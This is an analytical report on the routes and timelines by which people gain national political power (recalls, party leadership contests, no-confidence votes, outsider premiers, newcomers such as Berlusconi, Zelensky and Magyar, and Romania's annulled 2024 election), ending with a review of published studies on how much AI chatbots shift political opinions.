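Recalls of local officials in the United States reach a vote more often. Joshua Spivak, who tracks recalls, counted at least 508 petitions across the country in 2012 and 168 officials who faced a vote, according to Political Wire (2012). That suggests roughly one in three reached a vote, compared with one in 17 for California's state officials, although Spivak's figures compare officials with petitions. Local recalls need far fewer signatures than state ones, which probably explains much of the gap. Spivak thought money often determined whether a recall succeeded.

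These figures are a poor guide to how a well-funded campaign against an unpopular official would do. Many of the attempts were probably small protests with no serious chance of collecting enough signatures. The 11 votes in California, six of which removed the official, are also a selected group, since a campaign that can organise a large petition is likely to have more public support than one that can't.

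### What cheaper persuasion could speed up

The success of a recall petition depends on organisation as well as public opinion. In California, signatures equal to 12 per cent of the last vote for governor are enough to force a recall election, so an organised minority can start a recall that most voters oppose, as happened in 2021. Even a large majority may never get a vote if it is unorganised. Anyone who could persuade voters and organise volunteers much more cheaply would therefore gain most at the petition stage. The table shows the other stages of a recall of California's governor, based on the Secretary of State's 2024 guide.

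| Stage | Time allowed | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's reply to the notice | Up to 7 days | The governor |
| Approval of the petition form | Up to 10 days for each draft | State officials, and organisers who make no mistakes |
| Collecting signatures | Up to 160 days | Organisers |
| Checking signatures | Up to 60 business days | County officials |
| Withdrawal of signatures | 30 business days | Nobody |
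| Cost estimate and review | Up to 30 business days, then 30 days | State officials and the legislature |
| Certification to vote | 60 to 80 days | The lieutenant governor, within those limits |

If the organisers collected every signature overnight, officials finished their own work at once and the governor took the full week to reply, the vote would still come 109 days after the notice. That total includes 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days, and at least 60 days for the campaign. If officials instead used all the time the law gives them, including for a few shorter steps, the wait would be about 320 days.

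The same test gives a similar result for the 2003 recall. Counties did not have to send their first count of signatures to the state until 24 April, 30 days after the petition was approved. If the recall had qualified then instead of on 23 July, the organisers would have saved 90 of the 237 days. California's Democratic legislature slowed the procedure in 2017 by adding the withdrawal period and the cost review, while opponents were collecting signatures to recall Josh Newman, a Democratic state senator. Newman lost his seat in the recall, won it back in 2020 and later wrote the 2026 measure.

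Collecting signatures also takes physical work. Californians must sign the petition by hand, and an adult must declare under penalty of perjury that they witnessed each signature. Software could find likely supporters and direct volunteers to them, but it could not sign or act as a witness. Venezuela's opposition nevertheless collected its 3.4 million signatures in four days, so a large organisation can already finish this stage very quickly. The vote came 258 days after collection ended.

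Easier persuasion could also help an official facing recall. In 2021, only 43 Californians withdrew their signatures from the petition to recall the governor in the 30 business days allowed. A governor who could reach every signer with a convincing message might persuade far more of them to withdraw, and could send similar messages to voters before the recall vote.

Even a successful recall usually opens only one office. Schwarzenegger became governor in 2003, but Democrats kept their majorities in both chambers of the legislature. To win both chambers through recalls, a party with no seats would have to replace at least 41 members of the Assembly and 21 senators. That would take 62 petitions, each with signatures equal to 20 per cent of the last vote for the seat, and under the new rules the party would also have to win a second election for each seat.

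## Which changes of leader need no public vote?

Unlike recall, many changes of leader involve no public vote, and in some countries these are now the usual kind. Britain has changed its prime minister six times since the start of July 2016, and only the change in July 2024 followed a general election. *Uncomfortable, But Not Unconstitutional* (Craig, 2026) explains that the monarch must, by convention, appoint the person best placed to command a majority in the House of Commons. A majority party that changes its leader therefore changes the prime minister too.

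### Parties that replace their leader

After dozens of ministers resigned, Boris Johnson announced on 7 July 2022 that he would step down as leader of the Conservative Party. According to the Institute for Government's *Conservative Party leadership contest 2022*, candidates to succeed him needed nominations from 20 Conservative MPs. Eight candidates got them. The MPs narrowed the field over five ballots to Rishi Sunak, with 137 votes, and Liz Truss, with 113. Party members then voted by post over six weeks. The Independent reported that 172,437 people were eligible and that Truss won by 81,326 votes to 60,399. She became prime minister on 6 September, 61 days after Johnson's announcement.

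Sunak would have won if 10,464 of Truss's supporters had voted for him instead. The MPs' stage was even closer. Penny Mordaunt came third in the last ballot with 105 votes, and if five MPs had switched to her from Truss, Truss would have been eliminated before party members voted.

Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. This time a candidate needed 100 nominations, and only Sunak got them, so he became prime minister five days later without a vote of the members. The Institute for Government's *Conservative Party leadership contests* notes that a committee of backbench MPs sets the threshold for each contest, and in 2019 it was eight. Someone planning a bid therefore can't know how many nominations they will need until the contest begins.

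Andy Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester when Labour did badly in the local elections of May 2026. He could not stand for the Labour leadership because only MPs can. Josh Simons, the MP for Makerfield, gave up his seat, which allowed Burnham to stand there. UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* records that Burnham won 24,927 votes from an electorate of 77,462. Keir Starmer resigned as party leader four days after the by-election.

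A candidate for Labour leader needs nominations from a fifth of the party's MPs, which meant 81 out of 403. The Institute for Government's *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?* reports that 379 nominated Burnham, which left too few for a rival. Nominations from 323 would have been enough to prevent anyone else from standing. So party members had no vote, and Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, 32 days after the by-election.

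In Japan, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced on 7 September 2025 that he would resign. *A Primer for the 2025 LDP Presidential Election* (2025) explains how his Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) chose a successor. Its 295 lawmakers had one vote each, and about a million ordinary members shared another 295. If no candidate won a majority, the top two went to a runoff in which the lawmakers kept their 295 votes but the ordinary members had only 47, one for each regional branch.

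Sanae Takaichi won the runoff on 4 October by 185 votes to 156, and would have lost if 15 lawmakers had switched sides. The Japan Times (2025) suggested that Taro Aso, an 85-year-old former prime minister who led a faction of 43 lawmakers, may have given her the edge. He had told his faction to back whichever finalist had won more votes from ordinary members in the first round. Asia News Network's *Japan's ruling party presidential race could hinge on rank-and-file voters* notes that, because Ishiba left in the middle of his term as party leader, the LDP could have limited the contest to lawmakers and regional branches from the start, which would have given ordinary members even less say.

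Takaichi still had to win a vote in parliament, where the LDP had no majority, and its long-standing partner now left the coalition. AP (2025) reported that the LDP signed a deal with a new partner only the day before the vote. Together the two parties held 231 of the 465 seats in the lower house, two short of a majority. The Asia Business Daily's *Takaichi Elected as Japan's First Female Prime Minister, Ending Three-Month Political Vacuum* says that several independents seem to have made up the difference. She won 237 votes on 21 October and took office 44 days after Ishiba's announcement.

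### Parliaments that replace the government

Members of parliament can also hand power to another party. Under a constructive vote of no confidence, the motion to remove the government must also name the next prime minister. In Spain, a tenth of the lower house can propose such a motion. The house must wait at least five days before voting, and the motion needs 176 of the 350 votes to pass.

On 24 May 2018 a Spanish court found that Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy's party had profited from a corruption scheme. The next day the Socialists, who held only 84 seats, filed a motion to replace him with their leader, Pedro Sánchez, who was not then a member of parliament. It passed on 1 June by 180 votes to 169, and Sánchez took office on 2 June, eight days after the filing. The outcome depended on the leaders of the Basque Nationalist Party, a small regional party that had helped to pass Rajoy's budget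 the week before. Without its five votes, the motion would have fallen one vote short.

Poland's opposition tried the same method on 17 November 2026 and failed. Berliner Zeitung's *Donald Tusk übersteht Misstrauensvotum* reports that its motion against Prime Minister Donald Tusk won 200 of the 231 votes it needed. The governing parties cast 234 votes against it. Four defections would have left them with 230, exactly half the chamber and one short of a majority, but removing Tusk required 31 more members willing to make the conservative politician Marek Jurek prime minister. Under a constructive vote, a government that has lost its majority can therefore stay in office if its opponents can't agree on a successor.

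Tusk's weakness in the polls made no difference. One projection gave a united right-wing list 242 seats and the governing parties 212 at the next election, due in autumn 2027.

The Czech Republic doesn't require a no-confidence motion to name a successor, but its opposition has also failed, twice, to remove the same coalition. The second motion, on 1 October 2026, received 83 of the 101 votes it needed, according to Xinhua's *Czech gov't survives vote of no confidence* (2026).

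### Prime ministers from outside the parties

Parties that can't agree on one of their own sometimes accept an outsider. Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, resigned on 26 January 2021 after a small party left his coalition. When talks to rebuild it failed, President Sergio Mattarella turned to Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had never stood for election. Mattarella argued that an election during the pandemic would be dangerous. Draghi took office on 13 February, 18 days after Conte's resignation, and won confidence votes with the support of 262 senators and 535 members of the lower house. His government lasted until July 2022, when three of the parties backing it withheld their support, leading to an early election.

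Romania took much longer in 2026. The Social Democrats left the government in May in a dispute over spending cuts, and it fell. Digi24's *FT, despre Luca Niculescu* reports that several candidates failed to form a new one before President Nicușor Dan chose Luca Niculescu, a former journalist and ambassador who belongs to no party. Parliament approved his government on 20 October by 280 votes to 58, according to Mediafax's *Luca Niculescu, one month into his term as Prime Minister*. The far-right party AUR was leading the polls at the time, and the next parliamentary election was two years away.

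An outsider who takes office this way has no party to rely on. Niculescu's minority cabinet needs the Social Democrats. Within a month he had given one of them, the deputy prime minister Marian Neacșu, the power to supervise every ministry document that involves public spending. In *PSD hardliner Neacșu given super-powers in Romania's government*, the journalist Ernst called Neacșu "the man really in charge", a judgement consistent with Niculescu having no members of his own in parliament.

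### Deputies who succeed

If an American president dies, resigns or loses an impeachment trial, the vice president serves out the term. Nine vice presidents have become president this way, eight after a death and one after a resignation.

Gerald Ford, the only US vice president to take over after a president resigned, had not been elected vice president. Richard Nixon nominated him on 12 October 1973, two days after the previous vice president resigned. The Twenty-fifth Amendment requires a majority in each chamber of Congress to confirm such a nominee, which means 218 representatives and 51 senators when every member is present. Both chambers had confirmed Ford by 6 December. Nixon announced his own resignation on 8 August 1974, and Ford became president the next day, 301 days after his nomination. Before then, he had won elections only in one Michigan congressional district.

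Impeachment is much harder. The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, but the Senate has never reached the two-thirds it needs to convict. Andrew Johnson survived by one vote in 1868. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Donald Trump, ten short of two-thirds. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can also declare a president unable to serve, which makes the vice president acting president at once. But if the president objects, keeping him out takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is more than impeachment requires because the House can impeach by a simple majority.

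An impeachment can transfer power within weeks if enough legislators support it, as happened in Brazil in 2016. The lower house impeached President Dilma Rousseff on 17 April, and the Senate suspended her on 12 May, so Vice President Michel Temer became acting president 25 days after the lower house voted. The Senate removed Rousseff on 31 August, and Temer governed until the end of 2018. In South Korea, by contrast, an election must be held within 60 days of a president's removal. Where the deputy takes over, an impeachment can bring a newcomer to power only if they are already the deputy.

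### How many people and how long

Times in the table start on the day the predecessor announced or offered a resignation. For Spain, they start on the day the Socialists filed their motion. The last column gives the approximate time from this starting day in each case to the latest possible date for the next general election, or, for Ford, to the next presidential election.

| New leader | Whose agreement was needed | Days to taking office | Wait for an election |
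|---|---|---|---|
| Truss, 2022 | 20 MPs to stand, more to reach the final, then 70,863 party members | 61 | 31 months |
| Sunak, 2022 | 100 MPs, with no rival reaching 100 | 5 | 27 months |
| Takaichi, 2025 | 171 runoff votes in the party, then 233 members of the lower house | 44 | 37 months |
| Burnham, 2026 | 323 MPs, to shut out every rival | 28 | 38 months |
| Sánchez, 2018 | 176 members of the lower house | 8 | 26 months |
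| Draghi, 2021 | The president and a majority in each chamber | 18 | 28 months |
| Ford, 1974 | The president and 269 members of Congress, to become vice president | 1 | 27 months |

Labour won the 2024 general election with about 9.7 million votes, according to NDTV, roughly 137 times as many as Truss needed from party members to become leader. But Truss also depended on the parliamentary majority that millions of voters had given Johnson in 2019. Without it, winning the members' vote would have made her leader of the opposition.

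The day counts also exclude what happened before the vacancy. Labour MPs had turned against Starmer well before he resigned, and Sánchez had already lost two general elections as his party's leader. Unlike typical voters, the legislators who decide have careers at stake, usually know the candidates personally and hear from rival camps every day. Someone who is good at changing strangers' minds may find 323 MPs harder to persuade than 323 voters, but with so few people to convince, they can spend far more time on each one.

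### Seats that change hands between elections

A legislator who joins the other side changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. An empty seat changes it by one. A government with ten more seats than all its opponents combined therefore loses its majority after five defections.

Control of the US Senate changed in 2001 because one senator switched sides. The Senate had 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, and the Republican vice president's tie-breaking vote gave his party control. On 24 May, Senator Jim Jeffords of Vermont announced that he would leave the Republicans and side with the Democrats, who took control on 6 June, 17 months before the next regular Senate election. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, where Democrats lead 56 to 44, six defections to the Republicans would produce a 50–50 tie, and Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking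 vote would give Republicans control.

A government can lose its majority and stay in office. On 3 September 2019 a Conservative MP defected to the Liberal Democrats, which ended Boris Johnson's majority. Johnson remained prime minister, partly because his opponents had not agreed on a replacement.

By-elections, which fill single vacant seats in a parliament, are slower and let voters choose. In Britain they usually take place four to eight weeks after an MP announces a departure, according to PoliticsHome. The Institute for Government counts two by-election losses for Labour since the 2024 election, one to Reform UK and one to the Greens. Labour held 403 of the 650 seats in July 2026, so it could have lost 77 more and kept its majority. By-elections can end a very thin majority, as two or three defections can, but they hardly threaten one that large.

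In most American states, the governor can fill a vacant U.S. Senate seat until voters elect someone. In January 2025, the governors of Florida and Ohio appointed Ashley Moody and Jon Husted to replace Marco Rubio and JD Vance. Each appointee needed only the governor's approval and served for almost two years before the special elections of November 2026. Such appointments are quick, but vacancies are unpredictable, and a governor normally picks someone from the same party.

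### Advisers and appointees

Someone who wants influence rather than office may need to convince only one person. In December 2024 Starmer chose Peter Mandelson, a former Labour cabinet minister, as ambassador to Washington. Mandelson took up the post in February and was in the Oval Office in May when Donald Trump announced a trade deal with Britain. Starmer dismissed him in September 2025, after he had been in post for seven months, when new details emerged about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

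Elected leaders are harder to remove than ambassadors or advisers. Sunak kept his job for 20 months while far behind in the polls, and an American president can stay in office against the wishes of most of Congress. An ambassador or adviser must keep the confidence of the person who chose them, and may lose the job anyway if that person loses office. They also have to make their case again for each decision, because someone else has the power to sign or refuse. An appointment can also be a risk for the leader who makes it. OPB's *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) mentions Mandelson's appointment among the criticisms of Starmer before his party forced him out.

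### What holds unelected successors back

Party rules keep most outsiders from using the quick routes. In Britain's two traditional governing parties, a leadership candidate must already be an MP, and Labour also limits who can vote. In 2015 about 105,000 people paid £3 to vote in its leadership contest without becoming full members, but the party has since abolished that option. For the 2026 contest, Labour set the voter eligibility deadline at 25 June, three days after Starmer resigned, so a campaign to recruit thousands of new supporters would have had to start before there was a vacancy.

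A successor also inherits the parliament that the last election produced. Sánchez had enough allies to remove Rajoy, but parliament rejected his budget in February 2019, and he called an election for April, less than 11 months after taking office.

Opponents nearly always demand an early election when a new prime minister takes over between elections. Haddon argues in *Does Andy Burnham have a mandate?* that such a leader has a full constitutional right to govern as long as they have the confidence of MPs. She thinks an automatic election would weaken parliament's power to remove a prime minister, and suggests that MPs could instead hold a vote to confirm each new one. She sees keeping the public's support as a separate problem that the new leader has to solve after taking office.

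Some successors face the voters much sooner than others. Takaichi waited 110 days before her early election in February 2026, Johnson 141 days in 2019 and Theresa May 330 days in 2017. All three expected to gain seats. Sunak, who expected to lose, waited 618 days and lost. Burnham can wait until August 2029.

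## How quickly have newcomers won national power at the polls?

An outsider with no allies in parliament has to win an election to take power, and a few have done so within months. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's largest private television company, announced on 26 January 1994 that he was entering politics and became prime minister 104 days later. Péter Magyar, a Hungarian lawyer, became prime minister 819 days after he publicly broke with the ruling party. Most of the difference comes from how close the next election was when each man started.

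### Five newcomers who won

The five people in the table came to lead a government without first winning national elected office. Entry is the day they announced a movement or candidacy or, in Magyar's case, first attacked the government in public. The last column shows the number of days from entry until a parliament with a majority supporting them first met or approved their government.

| Newcomer | Entry | Deciding vote | Days to vote | Days to office | Days to majority |
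|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silvio Berlusconi, Italy | 26 January 1994 | 27 March 1994 | 60 | 104 | 114 |
| Simeon II, Bulgaria | 6 April 2001 | 17 June 2001 | 72 | 109 | 109 |
| Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine | 31 December 2018 | 21 April 2019 | 111 | 140 | 241 |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | 6 April 2016 | 7 May 2017 | 396 | 403 | 447 |
| Péter Magyar, Hungary | 10 February 2024 | 12 April 2026 | 792 | 819 | 819 |

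Simeon and Berlusconi both needed partners to form a majority. Simeon's movement won half of the 240 seats in Bulgaria's parliament. Berlusconi's coalition had a clear majority in the lower house but not in the Senate, where it survived its first confidence vote by 159 to 153.

All five took office within 44 days of the vote, but the time from entering the race to the vote ranged from 60 to 792 days. None of them brought forward the election that put him in office. Italy's president had dissolved parliament ten days before Berlusconi announced his entry, and Simeon entered ten weeks before a regular election. Zelensky declared his candidacy on the day the official presidential campaign opened. The short intervals therefore partly reflect a choice to enter late. Berlusconi's 104 days also exclude earlier work by his managers, who had been setting up his party, Forza Italia, since 1993.

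The choice of starting date matters most for Macron. He launched his movement, En Marche, in April 2016 but did not declare his candidacy until 16 November, 179 days before he took office.

Two of the five also had to work around party registration rules. Bulgarian courts refused to register Simeon's movement, so it ran under the registration of two tiny parties. Magyar had too little time to register his own party for the European Parliament election of June 2024, so he took over Tisza, which other people had set up in 2020, although CBS News' *Péter Magyar sworn in as Hungary's prime minister, ending Viktor Orbán's rule* describes him as its founder.

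### Fame and weak opponents

Most of these newcomers were already famous. Simeon had been Bulgaria's king from the age of six until the monarchy ended in 1946. Berlusconi's company ran three national television channels, and staff from its advertising arm helped choose his candidates. Zelensky, a comedian, had played a schoolteacher who becomes president in a popular television series. His rise took three and a half years, counting from the first episode in November 2015. Arnold Schwarzenegger was also already famous when he ran in California's recall election of 2003.

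Macron owned no television channel, but he had been economy minister for two years. He was new to elections rather than to government.

Established parties were also weak, though not always before the newcomer arrived. In Italy, bribery investigations had wrecked the Christian Democrats and the Socialists by the time Berlusconi entered. In France, the established parties collapsed while Macron was already campaigning. President François Hollande decided in December 2016 not to run again, and the conservative favourite, François Fillon, lost his lead after newspapers reported in January 2017 that his wife had been paid for work she might not have done. Bulgaria's governing alliance fell from 52 per cent of the vote in 1997 to 18 per cent in 2001, mostly because its voters moved to Simeon. A strong newcomer can therefore cause some of the collapse that seems to explain the victory.

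Hungary is the clearest exception. The older opposition parties were weak, but Viktor Orbán's governing Fidesz party held two-thirds of parliament and had won four elections in a row.

### Why Magyar waited two years

Magyar had been a Fidesz insider for years and had once been married to its justice minister. Few Hungarians knew him before 10 February 2024, when he resigned his posts at state companies during a scandal over a presidential pardon. He used Facebook and a long online interview to accuse the government of corruption, and then began touring the country.

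Magyar gained support very quickly. On 9 June, 120 days after his first attack, Tisza won 29.6 per cent of the vote and seven of Hungary's 21 seats in the European Parliament. Some independent polls put it ahead of Fidesz by the autumn. But the next national election was not due until the spring of 2026, and Orbán had no reason to call one sooner, so Magyar had to wait 672 days after the European vote for it.

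The wait probably helped Magyar, because Fidesz won 44.8 per cent in June 2024 and a national election on the same day would almost certainly have kept Orbán in power. Magyar also needed candidates for 106 single-member districts. Tisza had never contested a national parliamentary election before, according to *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM. Tisza won 53 per cent of the list vote in April 2026. After officials counted postal and other late votes, it had 141 of the 199 seats, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Fidesz and its ally fell from 135 seats to 52.

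The handover then took less than a month. The new parliament met on 9 May and elected Magyar prime minister that day. His ministers took their oaths on 12 May (Embassy of Hungary in Bucharest, *Hungary 2026*, 2026). Like Orbán in 2010, he has the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, which neither Berlusconi nor Simeon had.

Magyar's case is the best guide here to how quickly a newcomer can win power when starting without fame and far from an election. Serbia's Student List waited almost 18 months after demanding an early vote, a timeline closer to his than to Berlusconi's. Even Magyar had unusual help from the scandal and his inside knowledge of the ruling party.

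### Zelensky's early parliamentary election

Zelensky's party had no seats in parliament when he became president of Ukraine on 20 May 2019, and the next regular parliamentary election was not due until 27 October. The constitution bars dissolving parliament in the last six months of its term, so he had to dissolve it before 27 May to get an earlier election.

Ukraine's outgoing parliament chose the date of Volodymyr Zelensky's inauguration in 2019. The law allowed it to wait until after 27 May, the deadline for calling an early election. It chose 20 May, but one of the governing parties left the coalition on 17 May. The constitution gives parliament 30 days to form a new coalition before the president may dissolve it, and that period would have run past the deadline.

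Zelensky announced the dissolution in his inaugural speech and signed the decree the next day. He argued that the governing coalition had ceased to exist in 2016, so the 30 days had expired long before. Members of parliament challenged the decree in the Constitutional Court, which upheld it on 20 June. The election went ahead on 21 July, and his party won 254 seats in a chamber where 226 make a majority.

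The early vote came only 98 days ahead of schedule. If parliament had delayed Zelensky's inauguration by the week in dispute, he would have spent his first five months as president facing a legislature in which his party had no members.

France already held its parliamentary elections shortly after the presidential one, so Macron did not have to dissolve parliament. His party won 308 of 577 seats on 18 June 2017, six weeks after he won the presidency. Zelensky's party won its parliamentary election 13 weeks after he became president-elect.

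### Georgescu's surge in Romania

Călin Georgescu rose faster than any of the five winners but did not gain power. He ran for president of Romania in 2024 as an independent without party backing. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* describes him as almost unknown a few weeks before the vote, and OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024) puts his average support in the polls at 5 per cent. He led the first round on 24 November with more than two million votes, or 22.94 per cent.

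Georgescu was due to face Elena Lasconi, a liberal, in a runoff on 8 December. President Klaus Iohannis's term was to end on 21 December, so Georgescu could have become president within a month of his surprise result.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what happened next. On 28 November, Romania's national defence council announced that one candidate, clearly Georgescu, had received preferential treatment from TikTok, which had not labelled his videos as election material. After a losing candidate complained, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount, and on 2 December it confirmed the first-round result. Two days later, Iohannis declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election.

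International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) notes that Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff. The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Press Release, 6 December 2024* (2024) states that the ruling covered the entire electoral process. Candidates therefore had to register again, each with at least 200,000 signatures. Iohannis was to remain in office until voters chose a successor.

### What the court relied on

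The constitution requires the Constitutional Court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. The judges treated this as enough authority to annul the election without a new complaint. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) explains that they found Georgescu's campaign had misused social media algorithms and spread unlabelled advertising, which misled voters and gave him an unfair advantage over his rivals. They did not find that officials had miscounted the ballots.

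The other main ground was campaign spending. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing, but the intelligence reports described a large campaign. The judges thought this contradiction cast doubt on the fairness of the election.

His opponents as well as his supporters criticized the ruling. Lasconi, who had lost her place in the runoff, called it "trampling on democracy". *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, called it deeply concerning that the judges had reversed themselves within four days.

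The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) set standards for cases like Romania's, but did not judge the Romanian case itself. A court should annul an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances, under clear rules, and after giving the affected candidates a chance to respond. It should identify the violations precisely and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. It must also show convincingly that the violations may have changed the result, though it need not prove that they did. The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH argues in *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards* that the ruling failed the procedural tests.

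Some of the same standards favour the court. The Venice Commission accepted that foreign interference or serious breaches of campaign rules can justify an annulment, and that judges may need to reopen a result if new evidence appears. It also acknowledged that the effect of an online campaign is much harder to measure than that of lost ballots. But it warned that success on social media does not in itself mean a candidate has broken any rules.

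The unexplained spending gave the judges a serious reason to investigate. Their case was weaker on how much the campaign's breaches had affected the vote. Georgescu also complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations. Later evidence complicated the account of his support. ODIHR's *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), a report by international election observers, records that TikTok removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts. TikTok said the network had mainly promoted the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a far-right party with its own presidential candidate, and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu.

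Georgescu also lost at the European Court of Human Rights. The court rejected his main complaint because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. Its decision therefore did not endorse the annulment.

### Exclusion and the rerun

In January 2025 the government set the new first round for 4 May. Georgescu tried to run again, and even after the annulment, polls early in the year put him at around 40 per cent. On 26 February, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into his campaign. The Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy on 9 March, and the Constitutional Court upheld the rejection two days later.

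The bureau relied on the annulment itself, reasoning that Georgescu had breached a duty to defend democracy in 2024 and that it could not confirm he now met the conditions for candidates. ODIHR criticised eligibility tests that came from court rulings instead of clear legislation, because such tests made decisions less predictable and left room for arbitrary ones.

Many of Georgescu's voters could instead support George Simion, AUR's leader. Simion won 41 per cent in the first round, slightly more than the 37 per cent the two men had won together in November. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, came a distant second but won the runoff on 18 May with 53.6 per cent. He took the oath on 26 May, although ODIHR gives the date as 2 June.

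After the annulment, Romania's presidential runoff took place 161 days later than planned. Ukraine was faster, repeating its presidential runoff in December 2004, 35 days after the original. Austria took 196 days in 2016, partly because of faulty glue on postal voting envelopes. The Ukrainian and Austrian courts annulled only the runoff, so neither country had to reopen the list of candidates.

Georgescu's rapid rise probably contributed to the delay. A candidate on 5 per cent attracts little scrutiny, and most of the scrutiny of Georgescu began after the first round, when the only ways to stop him were to beat him in the runoff or interrupt the election. The Constitutional Court had excluded another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, on 5 October, 50 days before the first round, and the vote went ahead on time. That decision was also controversial. Ragone (2026), in *Preliminary Observations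 on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round*, reports suspicions that it was meant to help the Social Democrats' candidate reach a favourable runoff.

Some candidates surge suddenly and still take office on schedule. Alberto Fujimori, an obscure university administrator, was polling at only a few per cent a month before the first round of Peru's presidential election in April 1990. He came second, won the runoff in June and took office on 28 July, 111 days after the first round. Romania's case differed because hidden money and foreign help were suspected and a court was willing to act on its own initiative.

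The presidency would not have given Georgescu control of the government either. Romania's president nominates the prime minister and has a large role in defence and foreign policy, but cannot propose ordinary laws. He can dissolve parliament only after it has repeatedly failed to approve a government. Far-right parties held only about a third of the seats in the parliament elected on 1 December 2024. Fujimori also lacked a majority in Peru's Congress, and he closed it by force in 1992.

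### Newcomers who surged and faded

A list of winners cannot show how often newcomers succeed, because it leaves out those who failed. Many of the failures get little attention later, even if they once looked as promising as Macron or Magyar. The poll figures below are approximate peaks. The highest of many polls is likely to be too high, so part of each fall may be due to chance.

| Newcomer | High point in the polls | Result at the next national election |
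|---|---|---|
| SDP–Liberal Alliance, Britain | 50%, December 1981 | 25% and 23 of 650 seats, June 1983 |
| Ross Perot, United States | 39%, June 1992 | 19% and no electoral votes, November 1992 |
| Podemos, Spain | 28%, November 2014 | 21% and 69 of 350 seats, December 2015 |
| Brexit Party, Britain | 26%, June 2019 | 2% and no seats, December 2019 |
| Éric Zemmour, France | 17%, October 2021 | 7% in the first round, April 2022 |

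The SDP was new, but its leaders were former Labour ministers and its allies, the Liberals, were a much older party. Perot, a billionaire businessman, led both main candidates in the polls in June 1992, but he dropped out in July and returned in October. The Brexit Party won the European Parliament election in Britain six weeks after its launch. By December, Boris Johnson had become prime minister and won back many of the party's voters, and it had withdrawn from every seat the Conservatives were defending.

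Some of these newcomers might have governed if the election had come at their peak. The Brexit Party led some national polls in June 2019, when the next regular election was almost three years away. An early election was held six months later, in December, but the party was already past its peak. Podemos lasted longer and entered Spain's government as a junior partner in January 2020, six years after its launch.

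A success rate can't be calculated from the two tables, because they list only well-known cases and omit the many people who announced a campaign and never rose in the polls. Five winners would give a newcomer a one in four chance if there were 20 serious attempts, but one in a hundred if there were 500, and nobody has a complete count of attempts.

To judge how much fame helps, we also have to look at famous people who lost. George Weah, one of the best footballers in the world in the 1990s, ran for president of Liberia in 2005. He led the first round but lost the runoff, and did not become president until January 2018. In Peru, the almost unknown Fujimori defeated Mario Vargas Llosa, one of the most famous novelists in Latin America.

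## Do persuasion and an AI lead last until polling day?

Ross Perot and the Brexit Party both peaked about five or six months before a national vote and had lost much of their support by polling day. Someone who won voters over with AI could also lose them again. Rivals could also obtain equally good AI systems before the vote. A longer wait for the election makes both outcomes more likely.

### How far AI moves opinions

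Two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The study collected 76,977 responses, some from people who took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among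 people who had disagreed at the start.

These are points on a scale of agreement, so a ten-point shift does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. If everyone moved from 60 to 70, the average would rise by ten points without anyone changing sides.

The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, comes closer to an election because the researchers asked about candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they randomly assigned the 2,306 people in the American sample to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, put the average shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that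 the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially larger than he would expect from campaign ads.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Waldron (2026) reported in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. The presidential experiment produced the smallest shifts, perhaps because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. If so, chatbots would help a little-known newcomer more than a famous candidate, at least until voters had also heard about the newcomer from opponents.

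A third study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It reported four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI system or a human, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After further coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, they reached 9.7.

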